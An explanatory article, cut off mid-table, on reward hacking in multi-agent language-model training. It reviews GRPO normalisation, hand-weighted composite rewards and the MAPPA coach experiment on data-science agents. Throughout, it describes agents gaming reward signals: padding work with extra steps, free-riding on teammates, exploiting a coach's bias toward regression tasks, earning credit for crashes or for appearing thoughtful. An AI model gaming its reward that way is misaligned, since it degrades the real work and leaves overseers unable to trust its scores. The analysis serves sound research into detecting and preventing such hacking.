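# Reward hacking in multi-agent training when one metric is raised at the expense of others

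## How a team of agents is trained on a score made of several metrics

Reward hacking is a machine learning failure in which training raises a system's score but lowers the quality that its designers wanted the score to measure. It happens because designers can seldom specify everything they want, so they train on a proxy. Often the proxy combines several metrics into one number, and the system can raise whichever metric is easiest to raise while the others stagnate or fall. The problem is more complicated in teams of AI agents (language models that divide a task, call tools such as a code interpreter and pass results to one another), because the gains and losses can fall on different agents.

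### Training by comparison

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could produce in reply to a prompt. A model viewed this way is called a policy, and reinforcement learning changes it through repeated rounds of training. In each round, the policy produces several outputs, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The next round starts with the updated model.

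The scorer can be a model trained on human preferences, another language model, or a program that checks answers. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe all three as lossy compression. The preference model reduces many human judgements to a single number, the language model passes on its own blind spots, and the program ignores how the model being trained reached its answer. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward, and what the designers want is called the true objective.

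Whether a reward counts as high depends on the comparison. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares outputs with one another. The method samples a group of outputs to the same question (64 in the paper's own experiment, which trained a single model), scores them, and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

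Suppose a model answers a maths problem four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.43. The right answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from them.

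Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in a merged score. Rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and 0 produce the same four advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If all four answers are wrong and one earns 0.01 points for tidy formatting, training reinforces the formatting as strongly as it would a lone correct answer worth 1 point. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division also gives extra weight to questions on which the answers vary little in correctness. Some researchers would drop the division, but that weakens what the model learns from hard questions it only occasionally gets right.

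### Scoring results and scoring steps

*DeepSeekMath* describes both outcome rewards, which score the final result, and process rewards, which score individual steps towards it. With an outcome reward, every token (word fragment) in an output receives the same advantage. With process rewards, a separate model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that point onwards, so an early step also gets credit for the good steps it leads to.

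A similar distinction applies when a language model does the scoring. In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) distinguish a judge, which evaluates finished outputs against fixed criteria, from a coach, which scores each agent's every action during training. Their coach gives each action a mark from 0 to 10 based on the agent's role, its input, what it did, and what its tools returned, including error messages. Even a run that fails completely can then provide a useful training signal, because some of its steps were sensible. But scoring every action also gives agents more ways to game the score. Zhang's survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists padding the work with extra steps as a typical risk of process rewards.

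### Several agents, one result

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic set-up, in which several agents take turns on a task. The agents may share one set of weights and differ only in their instructions, or each may have its own weights. At the end, the whole run receives one outcome reward. GRPO compares this reward with those of other runs at the same task, then gives every output of every agent in the run the same advantage.

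Giving every agent the same score is crude. If a search agent finds the right document and a writing agent misquotes it, training discourages the good search along with the bad quotation. An agent that contributes almost nothing to a successful run also gets the same credit as the others, which Zhang calls free-riding. Deciding how much each agent or action contributed is the problem of credit assignment, and it gets harder as runs grow longer because a single score covers more decisions. A coach addresses this problem directly. When an agent cannot open a file that an earlier agent should have produced, the coach used by Li, Ren and Yan gives the earlier agent a lower score.

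A second difficulty is that GRPO assumes the outputs in a group answer the same prompt. In a team, the second agent works on whatever the first one wrote, which differs from run to run, so differences between its outputs may reflect its input as well as the quality of its work. Li, Ren and Yan therefore replace GRPO with a method that normalises over the whole batch of actions by all agents. Feng and colleagues warn that normalising across agents can make training updates erratic. Agents with different roles act at different frequencies and in different situations, so one agent's average reward may stay above or below the common mean. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, since the first normalises a coach's scores for single actions and the second a shared result, but it remains unsettled what an agent should be compared with. Most of the multi-agent papers in Zhang's collection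 use GRPO.

### Merging the metrics

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the usual reason for combining rewards, which is that no single signal captures everything the designers want, but the training algorithm needs one number. The resulting composite reward typically contains a primary reward, such as correctness, and one or more auxiliary rewards, such as brevity. The simplest method is to multiply each metric by a weight and add the products. Designers can also set constraints, rescale each metric before adding, or have a coach assign a score after seeing all the metrics. Zhang finds that the larger and more practical systems combine several kinds of reward by default, and that their designers set every weighting by hand.

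Hand-set weights can go wrong in a way that is easy to calculate. Imagine a customer-support team with two metrics, the share of problems it solves and the share of its replies that are polite. The company cares mostly about solutions, and its true objective gives them a weight of 0.9 and politeness 0.1. The engineers, for want of a better idea, weight the two equally. Here are three policies that training might reach:

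| Policy | Problems solved | Polite replies | Proxy, equal weights | Proxy, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 30% | 95% | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.365 |
| C | 60% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, a move from A to B raises the proxy from 0.55 to 0.625 but halves the true objective. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) calls this kind of error misweighting, where the proxy includes the right things but weights them wrongly.

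The example meets the formal test proposed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). A proxy and a true objective form a hackable pair if there are two policies, one of which scores higher on the proxy and the other on the true objective. Reward hacking is a move from the truly better policy to the one with the higher proxy reward. Metric gaming is the special case in which the move raises one metric in a score and neglects or harms others.

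Adjusting the weights only partly fixes the problem. At 0.6 and 0.4, the proxy correctly ranks A above B again, but it still ranks C above A. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policy can be any rule, including one that chooses at random, a reversal is possible unless the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true objective does, or one of the two gives every policy the same score. This is a strict test because a reversal anywhere among the possible policies counts, even if training may never go near it. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given composite reward does damage in practice.

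### Who bears the loss

In the support team, one metric rises at the expense of another within the same task. This is metric against metric.

A team that faces two types of task may also improve on the type its scorer marks more generously and get worse at the other, while its average score rises. Li, Ren and Yan suspect that this happened to their own agents, which drifted towards one of two types of data-science task. Metrics averaged over all tasks would hide this shift, and only a breakdown by task type would show it.

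Agents in a team can also work against each other. If each agent earns its own reward, an agent can score well by doing the easy sub-tasks and leaving the hard ones to the others. If all agents share one reward, an agent can score well by free-riding on the others' work. In both cases the agent's score overstates its contribution, and the team as a whole may do worse.

### Older theory: what happens to the things nobody measures

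Economists described this problem in human workplaces much earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Factory workers paid by the piece may likewise produce more pieces of lower quality. On this account, incentive pay not only makes people work harder but also affects how they divide their attention among their duties.

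In their model, a building contractor divides his attention between finishing on time, which the client can measure, and care and courtesy, which she cannot. A job done with no care is worth nothing to her. An hour of work is equally burdensome to him on either task, so if she offers a bonus for punctuality, he spends all his hours on that and the job becomes worthless. A fixed wage does better, provided that he is willing to do some work without a bonus and will divide it as she asks. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the same attention become harder to measure. The nearest counterpart in AI training would be to leave a metric out of the reward, or to give it a small weight, when improving it takes effort away from something that no metric covers.

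They also argue that bonuses for individual projects pull people away from joint work when nobody can tell who contributed what to it. They say an employer who can design the jobs should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. The designers of an agent team choose its roles, so they could in principle do the same.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) apply this idea to AI in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but the machine's proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. They prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

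This need not be disastrous, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's total utility eventually falls below any given level if two further conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall very low. Their example is a recommender system whose owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, variety of content and the well-being of the community. Whichever two of these the proxy contains, total utility rises at first and later falls below where it began. The unlimited loss should not be applied literally to language models, since a metric such as accuracy cannot go below zero. The early rise is still a useful warning, because a designer who looks only at the start of training will see everything improving.

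Both theories attribute the damage to what the score leaves out, so the natural remedy is to measure more things and add them to the score, which sometimes works. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, all equally valuable to the owner. If the proxy score gives a point only for the attic, a clean attic alone scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the bedroom also earns a point, the score no longer ranks any outcome above one the owner prefers, even though the kitchen still earns nothing.

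But suppose the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, and the robot earns one point for each. Every room now counts, yet the attic and bedroom together (two points, worth 2.5) outscore the kitchen alone (one point, worth 3). Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the same point using a model descended from Holmstrom and Milgrom's, in which a system with limited effort can neglect a quality that the score does measure if its weight is too low. They define "too low" as below the designers' own weight for that quality, which is not quite right. When total effort is fixed, the effort a quality receives depends on its weight relative to all the others, so a somewhat underweighted quality can still receive too much effort if the only other quality is unmeasured.

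Metrics also differ in how easy they are to satisfy, so the weights are only part of the difficulty. Li, Woo and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of GRPO, that scoring a hard metric and an easy one alike pulls training towards the easy one, even when both measure something worthwhile.

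## A coach that scores three agents on data-science tasks

Li, Ren and Yan propose having a language model combine the metrics, instead of a formula with fixed weights that treats every case alike. In their method, MAPPA (short for multi-agent training with per-action process rewards from AI feedback), the language model acts as a coach and scores every action of every agent. They say the coach can also spot when an agent raises one metric at the expense of others. On data-science tasks, the team of agents improved at first. Later in training, it kept its gains on one type of task and lost them on the other.

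### The pipeline

The tasks come from DSBench, a benchmark styled after Kaggle's data-science competitions. Each task supplies a table of examples with known answers and a second table with the answers missing, and the team must write and run code that predicts the missing answers. The answer is a category in classification tasks, such as whether a patient will have a stroke, and a number in regression tasks, such as the price of a house.

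Three agents work in sequence. The Data Engineer cleans the data and saves the prepared tables as files. The Modeler uses them to train a predictive model and saves it. The Analyst then loads the model and the prepared test table and writes the predictions to a final file. All three start as copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but each has its own weights, so training one agent doesn't change the others. Li, Ren and Yan trained the team on 64 tasks and tested it on six others, four classification and two regression.

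### How the coach scores an action

The coach, one of Google's Gemini models, gives each action a score from 0 to 10. Li, Ren and Yan found that this scale worked better than decimals between 0 and 1, probably because ratings out of ten are so common in language models' training text. Their guidelines reserve 8 and 9 for code that ran, saved every required file and followed a sound method. An attempt whose code had errors gets 4 or 5, and an agent that produced nothing useful gets 0 or 1.

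Much of the coach's prompt deals with missing files. If the Analyst's code crashes, for example because the prepared test table does not exist, the prompt instructs the coach to check which files the earlier agents saved. If the test table is missing, the Data Engineer is at fault, and if the trained model is missing, the Modeler is. If both files exist, the fault is in the Analyst's own code. These rules are easy to apply because the coach only has to look at a list of files and doesn't have to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently.

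The guidelines only partly follow this principle. They give a 2 or 3, hardly better than the score for useless work, to an agent whose code crashed because of another agent's earlier failure. A blog post by the same researchers, *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* (2026), gives a more lenient example, in which the Data Engineer gets 3 for leaving out the file and the Analyst, which correctly tried to load it, gets 6. A coach that followed the guidelines would give the Analyst a 2 or 3 and so discourage it from doing its job.

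The coach can also catch faults that cause no crash. One Data Engineer, preparing data for stroke prediction, listed the columns for its code to process before creating some new ones, so the code silently dropped the new columns. The coach noticed the mistake and gave the work the equivalent of 6 out of 10.

For the Analyst's last action, the coach also receives measurements of how good the predictions were, and these limit the score it may give:

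| Highest score allowed | Classification: ROC-AUC | Regression: RMSE as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.85 or more | under 10% |
| 8 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 10% to 25% |
| 6 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 25% to 50% |
| 4 | 0.55 to 0.65 | over 50% |
| 3 | under 0.55 | (no such band) |

ROC-AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. RMSE, the root mean squared error, measures the typical size of the model's errors, expressed here as a percentage of the range of the true values.

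The regression limits are more lenient than the classification limits. A classifier that ignores its input has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so its Analyst can get at most 3. A regression model that ignores its input and always predicts the average has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of the true values. If those values are spread evenly over their range, the RMSE is 29% of the range, and the Analyst can get a 6. If they follow a bell curve about six standard deviations wide, it is 17%, and the Analyst can get an 8.

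### From scores to training updates

The training algorithm, REINFORCE++, turns the scores into advantages in three steps. It divides each score by 10 and subtracts a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = score / 10 − 0.01 × drift

The drift term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Next, the algorithm adds up the rewards from each action to the end of that agent's work on the task, with later rewards counted in full. This sum is called the return-to-go. Finally it compares each return with those of all the other actions in the batch, whichever agent took them:

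advantage = (return-to-go − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

Li, Ren and Yan rejected GRPO because the later agents' inputs differ from run to run. To avoid this, they considered training one agent at a time while holding the earlier ones fixed, but that would take a separate set of runs for each agent, and the agents could not adapt to one another. They also expect normalisation over a whole batch to reduce the noise in the coach's scores.

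The return-to-go can give the best-scored action the lowest advantage. Suppose the Modeler takes three actions, which the coach scores 4, 6 and 8. Without the drift penalty, the returns are 1.8, 1.4 and 0.8. If the batch has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages are +1.6, +0.8 and −0.4. The action with the best score gets the only negative advantage because nothing came after it. Averaged over many runs, this does little harm, since a better final action still gets a higher advantage than a worse one, but it makes individual updates noisier.

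A more serious problem is that scores are never negative, so every extra action raises the return of earlier ones. A Modeler that does a perfect job in one action earns a return of 1, while one that takes five actions at 5 points each earns 2.5 for the first. This could encourage the step-padding that Zhang's survey associates with process rewards. Limits on the number of turns contain the problem. The paper allows the Data Engineer three turns, the Modeler five and the Analyst two, while the README of the *MAPPA* code repository (2026) allows each agent four. Li, Ren and Yan do not report how many turns the agents took on the data-science tasks, so it is unclear whether any padding occurred.

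Each agent's return also sums only its own scores, so the Data Engineer's return includes its later scores but not the Modeler's or the Analyst's. The coach is given the measured results only when it scores the Analyst's last action, so the other two agents train entirely on scores assigned without those results.

### Weighing metrics against one another

Li, Ren and Yan give the coach accuracy and F1 for classification tasks, and RMSE and mean absolute error for regression tasks. They write that the coach weighs these metrics in context instead of averaging them or picking one, penalises agents for optimising one metric at the expense of others, and traces poor results to the agent responsible.

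In an example from their blog post, a classifier has an accuracy of 0.89 but an F1 of only 0.23. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags. If one patient in ten has a disease, a model that calls everyone healthy is 90% accurate, yet its F1 for the disease is zero. A plain average of 0.89 and 0.23 is 0.56, which looks passable, but the coach concluded that the model was not learning the real pattern and gave it 4 out of 10.

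This scoring is sensible, and a fixed formula could easily miss the problem, but there is little evidence that the scoring protected the training run. Li, Ren and Yan compare the trained team only with the same team before training. They have no run in which the coach receives only one metric or a formula replaces the coach, so their results don't show how much the weighing contributed.

It is also unclear what would lead the coach to penalise an agent for improving one metric at the expense of others. The published excerpts from its prompt contain no instruction to do so, and the README's description of the coach's inputs and scores doesn't mention one. The full prompt may include such a rule, or the coach may weigh the metrics without being told to. The only firm rule about metrics in the excerpts is the table of limits, which uses one metric for each type of task, so under those excerpts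 the coach must use its own judgement to score an agent with a high ROC-AUC and a poor F1.

Tracing poor results to the right agent is even harder. According to the README, the coach scores the Data Engineer before the Modeler starts work, so it has no predictions to measure. It can avoid marking the Analyst down for a poor result, but it cannot lower the Data Engineer's score later.

The test results also do not settle whether the coach kept the agents from neglecting F1. Among the runs that delivered predictions, average accuracy rose from 0.69 before training to 0.89 after 11 epochs (passes through the training tasks), while F1 rose only from 0.29 to 0.31. After 21 epochs, accuracy was still 0.89 and F1 had fallen to 0.26. This resembles the pattern that the coach marked down in the example, but the averages cover only seven to nine runs at each point, on a changing mix of tasks, so they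 do not prove that the agents neglected F1.

### Classification falls back

A run succeeds if the team delivers usable predictions, however inaccurate. Li, Ren and Yan report success rates at three points, and the number of runs behind each percentage follows from their totals of 16 classification and 8 regression runs:

| Task type | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 43.8% (7 of 16) | 56.2% (9 of 16) | 43.8% (7 of 16) |
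| Regression | 62.5% (5 of 8) | 87.5% (7 of 8) | 87.5% (7 of 8) |
| Both | 50.0% (12 of 24) | 66.7% (16 of 24) | 58.3% (14 of 24) |

Both types improved at first. Then classification fell back to where it had started, while regression kept its success rate and its predictions went on improving. In successful regression runs, RMSE fell from 9.5% of the range at epoch 11 to 8.0% at epoch 21. (The authors also calculate quality metrics that count failed runs, and these point the same way.)

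The obvious suspicion is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training tasks and gets worse at new ones. Li, Ren and Yan doubt that this is the whole story, because regression did not suffer. They therefore compared the coach's scores on the two types of task. This table shows how many more points, on average, each agent received for regression than for classification:

| Epoch | Data Engineer | Modeler | Analyst |
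|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.15 | +0.51 | +1.80 |
| 11 | +1.40 | +1.06 | +1.17 |
| 21 | +1.67 | +1.02 | +0.77 |

They hypothesize that the agents learned to exploit the coach's preference for regression, and they blame a limitation they call statelessness. The coach handles each action in a separate call, without access to its earlier scores or any information that they are being used for training. If it scores one type of task too generously for ten epochs, it can't detect the pattern.

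### Did the agents exploit the coach?

The drop in classification amounts to two runs out of 16, in a single training run. Epoch 11 also stands out partly because the authors picked it for having the highest success rate. They tested the team every two training steps over 84 steps, which makes 42 checkpoints after the start. If every run had an unchanging 50% chance of success, at least one of those checkpoints would show 16 or more successes out of 24 about 96% of the time, and later checkpoints would tend to look worse. This calculation exaggerates the role of chance, since some tasks are reliably easy or hard and success then varies less. Li, Ren and Yan also report that the classification metrics peaked around steps 44 to 48 and then declined, so the pattern does not rest on three checkpoints alone. But it needs repeating with more tasks and several training runs. (The authors acknowledge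 the small samples, the single run and the optimistic choice of checkpoint.)

Even if the decline is real, regression may have deserved its higher scores. The coach's guidelines give low scores for crashes and missing files, and classification runs failed more often even before training. Regression's lead in success rate was 19 percentage points at epoch 0, 31 at epoch 11 and 44 at epoch 21. The Data Engineer's score gap widened over the same period. Li, Ren and Yan connect that widening with the specialisation, but the cause could run the other way, with the coach scoring classification lower as the work got worse. The Analyst's score gap shrank while regression's lead in success rate grew, which is hard to reconcile with either explanation.

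The coach's preference also did not grow overall. The three gaps averaged 1.15 points at epoch 0, 1.21 at epoch 11 and 1.15 at epoch 21.

The blog post goes further than the paper and describes the coach as scoring regression actions above "equivalent" classification actions, a preference that the researchers had not programmed and that the agents "discovered and exploited". But the published gaps compare average scores for each type of task, without matching equally good actions. Part of the preference may also come from the prompt, at least for the Analyst, because the limits on its score are easier to satisfy in regression. A better test would compare the coach's scores with human experts' scores for the same actions, or look only at runs that succeeded.

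Some of the figures do look like reward hacking, because the proxy rose while the thing it stood for fell. Between epochs 11 and 21, the average of the three agents' coach scores rose slightly, from 5.87 to 5.96, while the team's success rate fell from 66.7% to 58.3%. The whole increase came from the Data Engineer, whose score rose from 5.09 to 5.60. These changes are too small to prove much. Li, Ren and Yan name this pattern as a key risk for larger teams, and recommend tracking simple behaviour such as response length and the rate of tool calls alongside the coach's scores.

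It is harder to see how the agents could have exploited the coach's preference for regression, because they do not choose their tasks. According to the README, the training data contains about 47% classification and 53% regression tasks, and sampling preserves that balance. An agent therefore cannot collect more of the bonus by switching to regression. If the coach simply adds a point to every regression score, an agent also cannot earn that point on a classification task by changing its behaviour.

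A likelier route runs through the normalisation. Imagine that an agent can do good or poor work on either type of task, that good work earns one point more than poor work, and that the coach adds 1.5 points for regression. With equal numbers of each, the advantages would be:

| Action | Coach's score | Advantage within the whole batch | Advantage within the same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, regression | 7 | +1.39 | +1 |
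| Poor work, regression | 6 | +0.28 | −1 |
| Good work, classification | 5.5 | −0.28 | +1 |
| Poor work, classification | 4.5 | −1.39 | −1 |

Comparing scores across the batch makes poor regression work more likely and good classification work less likely. With enough attempts at each task, these errors would cancel out, because good work still scores a point above poor work. But MAPPA makes only two attempts at a task in each epoch. If both attempts at a classification task are good, training makes the agent less likely to repeat that work. The agent may then settle into its habits on regression tasks and keep abandoning useful ones on classification tasks. The coach's bias would therefore harm classification performance even if no agent had learned to exploit it.

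GRPO would have removed this bias because it subtracts the mean score of attempts at the same task, which cancels any bonus they all share. The objection to GRPO is also weakest for the Data Engineer, the agent whose gap widened throughout, because it starts each task with the same input in every run. A simple test of the explanation would be to subtract each agent's average score for each type of task before normalising. If classification still declined, the difference in average scores would not be the cause.

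The paper's main text and the README name the coach as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the appendix names Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which model scored the agents, because the two may well differ in how they score the two types of task.

Li, Ren and Yan also used the method to train another team of three agents on competition mathematics, where success is simpler to measure because the final answer is either right or wrong. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, accuracy on 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 49.2% to 66.7% at the best checkpoint. The agents also made more successful tool calls and wrote shorter responses. The coach still gave the equivalent of 8 out of 10 to an agent that got stuck on a geometry problem, because the agent had tested one of its own assumptions and corrected it. Such scores can teach good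 habits, but an agent could also earn them by looking thoughtful without solving anything.

### A coach with a memory

Li, Ren and Yan suggest giving the coach access to the training history, so that it could see that it had been scoring regression 1.2 points higher and check whether this was creating an imbalance. It could also reward agents first for finishing the task and later in training for the quality of the result. Li, Ren and Yan do not discuss the drawback that if the coach changes its standards between epochs, researchers can no longer tell from a rising score whether the agents have improved. The researchers would then need a separate measure that the coach does not control.

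*Agent-as-a-Coach* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, implements the idea. Its coach is itself an agent with tools. The coach keeps a memory between evaluations, looks up running statistics on its own scores, checks for bias towards a type of task, and writes notes to guide its later scoring. The experiment uses the same kind of three-agent data-science team, again built on Qwen3-4B.

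The abstract describes the preliminary result as "adaptive rebalancing", meaning that performance on classification and regression swung in opposite directions. It gives neither success rates nor the size of the swings.

Opposite swings in classification and regression performance may show that the coach changed its scoring when one type of task lagged, and that the agents responded. But the agents take time to respond, and a coach that keeps correcting in the meantime will overshoot, favouring classification until regression lags and then doing the reverse. When training stopped, the team would still be better at one type of task, and which type would depend on when it stopped. The result would count as balance only if the swings shrank, or if performance on both types ended up higher than under the old coach.

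*Agent-as-a-Coach* also claims that a coach without memory cannot produce such swings, which seems too strong. Each agent uses the same weights for both types of task, so training on one can damage the other whether or not the coach has memory. In the original experiment, where the coach had no memory, classification got worse between epochs 11 and 21 while regression errors fell, which is at least half of such a swing. To show that the swings depend on memory, the researchers would need to run the coach several times with memory and several times without it, all from the same starting point.

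Memory is also more complicated than necessary for correcting a coach that scores one type of task too high across the board. Subtracting the average score for each type would be simpler and could not overshoot in the same way. Memory would be more useful for biases that the designers did not anticipate, since the coach could in principle detect that it gives higher scores to long explanations or a particular modelling method. It would still need an independent measure of the work's quality to judge whether the difference was deserved, because its own past scores cannot show that.

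### Working backwards from the result

The paper's other proposal, reward backpropagation, would bring the measured result into the scores of all the agents. At present the coach criticises whatever an agent could have done better, without knowing whether it mattered. The proposal adds a second pass. The coach first scores each step as before. After the run it starts from the final result and asks how much of it the last step explains, then hands whatever remains unexplained to the step before, and so on back to the beginning. The score for each step combines the two judgements:

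combined score = α × quality of the step + β × contribution to the result

The designers choose the weights α and β. The contributions should add up to the value of the final result, but only approximately, because the coach works them out in words.

In the earlier example, the Data Engineer's code silently dropped its new columns. If the final predictions are poor, and the coach finds that the Analyst applied the model correctly and the Modeler chose a reasonable method, it assigns most of the blame to the Data Engineer, whose combined score falls below the original 6. If the predictions are good despite the mistake, the score hardly changes.

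Li, Ren and Yan expect this to make the scores harder to game, because an agent could no longer earn a high contribution score just by impressing the coach with its method, but they have not tested it. The same coach would decide who contributed what, so its biases could still affect the scores. The designers must also combine the several metrics of a data-science result into a single value before the coach can divide it among the agents. To treat classification and regression fairly, they would have to decide what RMSE is as good as a ROC-AUC of 0.85. The existing limits equate it with an RMSE of under 10% of the target's range, but if a few extreme values stretch that range, a regression model can sometimes meet this standard by predicting the average.

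## Scores that count failed attempts

When a run of the data-science team fails, it produces no predictions to measure. Li, Ren and Yan therefore report two versions of each quality metric. The raw version averages only successful runs, while the fair version assigns every failed run a fixed poor value.

Raw metrics can rise because a team fails more often. Suppose a team is 90% accurate on two easy tasks and 60% accurate on two hard ones, an average of 75%. If training then causes the team's code to fail on the hard tasks, the average includes only the easy ones and rises to 90%. A fair metric that counts each failed task as 50% accurate would fall from 75% to 70%.

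### Recomputing the published figures

Li, Ren and Yan count a failed run as an accuracy of 0.5, an F1 of 0, and a mean absolute error (MAE) or RMSE of 50% of the range. The fair metric is then:

fair metric = success rate × raw metric + failure rate × fixed value

At epoch 0, 43.8% of classification runs succeeded, with a raw accuracy of 0.690, so fair accuracy was 0.438 × 0.690 + 0.562 × 0.5 = 0.583. For RMSE, where lower is better, the sum is 0.625 × 9.8% + 0.375 × 50% = 24.9%. The formula reproduces the other published figures too:

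| Metric | Epoch 0 | Epoch 11 | Epoch 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, raw | 0.690 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Accuracy, fair | 0.583 | 0.719 | 0.670 |
| F1, raw | 0.288 | 0.309 | 0.263 |
| F1, fair | 0.126 | 0.174 | 0.115 |
| RMSE, raw | 9.8% | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| RMSE, fair | 24.9% | 14.6% | 13.2% |

Raw accuracy is the same at epochs 11 and 21. Fair accuracy falls because two more of the 16 classification runs failed.

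A fair metric mixes reliability with quality, so large gains are easy to misread. Fair RMSE improved by 41% between epochs 0 and 11, but it would have fallen to 14.8% even if successful runs had predicted no better than before, because seven of the eight regression runs produced predictions, up from five. The researchers' forum post, *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, lists gains of 38% in F1 and 41% in RMSE without mentioning that these are fair figures, while the raw gains were 7% and 3%.

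The classification success rate was the same at epochs 0 and 21, so the whole rise in fair accuracy, from 0.583 to 0.670, comes from higher accuracy in the successful runs. That increase may partly reflect which tasks succeeded. The team made four attempts at each of four classification tasks, so the seven successes at each epoch could come from just two tasks, and those two could differ between epochs. The fair metric corrects for the number of failures but not for the difficulty of the tasks that failed. Results for each task would be needed to tell whether predictions improved on the same tasks.

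### What a failure should cost

The size of a gain also depends on the fixed value assigned to failures. If failures counted as 0 instead of 0.5, fair accuracy at the three checkpoints would be 0.302, 0.500 and 0.389. The gain up to epoch 11 would be 66% instead of 23%, and the later loss would be 22% instead of 7%. The ranking is more robust, since epoch 11 scores highest of the three with any fixed value below 0.889.

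The three fixed values also differ in how poor a result they represent. An accuracy of 0.5 matches a coin toss between two categories. An F1 of 0 is the worst possible, whereas a coin toss would score about 0.17 if one case in ten is positive. An RMSE of 50% is far worse than the 17% or 29% that a model would typically get by always predicting the average.

One way to make the standards consistent is to ask what an agent could score without learning anything. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) calculates such a "do-nothing" score for each competition in its tests. For ROC-AUC it is 0.5, and for RMSE it is the error of the best constant prediction. *DSBench* (2024), the paper behind the team's tasks, measures results from a baseline in a similar way:

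score = (result − baseline) / (best result − baseline), or 0 if this is negative

*iML* (2026) uses a simpler rule that converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and gives failed attempts 0. A random ranking has a ROC-AUC of 0.5, so it still gets half the maximum score.

### High accuracy beside a low F1

The researchers write in their blog post that the model with 89% accuracy and an F1 of 23% had just learned to predict the majority class. That is not quite right if F1 refers to the rarer class, because a model that always predicted the majority class would have an F1 of zero.

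Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 39 patients, 16 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 89.3% and its F1 is 0.23. Calling everyone healthy would have been slightly more accurate, at 90%. The model may have learned very little, or it may rank patients well but have too high a threshold for flagging them. In the second case, lowering the threshold would raise F1 without retraining.

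The team's averages at epoch 11 are even harder to interpret, because nine runs that each have an F1 of about 0.31 would give the same average as three excellent runs and six that found no positive cases.

At epoch 21, fair accuracy was above its starting value but fair F1 was below it, so whether training helped depends on which metric is used. Li, Ren and Yan write that successful classification runs maintained their quality after epoch 11. This is true of accuracy, but raw F1 fell by 15%.

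### If the fair metric were the reward

Li, Ren and Yan used the fair metrics to evaluate the team and choose a checkpoint. The training reward came from the coach.

Using fair accuracy as a reward would create a loophole, because a failed attempt would score higher than a submission with accuracy below 0.5. On a task with ten equally common categories, an accuracy of 0.4 is four times the chance level, yet a crash would earn more. Because crashed runs would score higher than honest attempts at hard tasks, training would make crashes more likely even if the agents never planned them. RMSE has the same loophole when the error would be above 50%. F1 does not, because a failed attempt scores zero and no submission can score lower.

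The obvious fix is to score a failure below any valid result. *MLE-Dojo* (2025), a test environment for machine-learning agents, scores a failure relative to the worst valid score any model achieved on the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) uses a similar ordering in the reward for training a single model. A valid submission gets its measured score, generally between −1 and 1, and a program that fails completely gets −10. A failed program also gets 0.1 for each expected message it prints, such as confirmation that it loaded the data. A separate copy of the model adds the print statements to the code, because the agent being trained could otherwise get this credit by printing the messages without doing the work.

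How low the score for a failed attempt must be depends on what else is in the reward. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Tian and Yang (2026) subtract a penalty for the time each attempt takes. This helped their single model earn more reward within a fixed time budget than ordinary reinforcement learning did. But if the penalty is 0.3 an hour and a failure is worth 0, a valid attempt worth 0.5 that takes two hours nets −0.1, which is less than a program gets for crashing in the first minute.

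A very low value has its own cost if the training algorithm normalises rewards as GRPO does. Imagine four attempts at a task, of which one fails and the others score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Value of a failure | Advantage of 0.7 | Advantage of 0.8 | Advantage of 0.9 |
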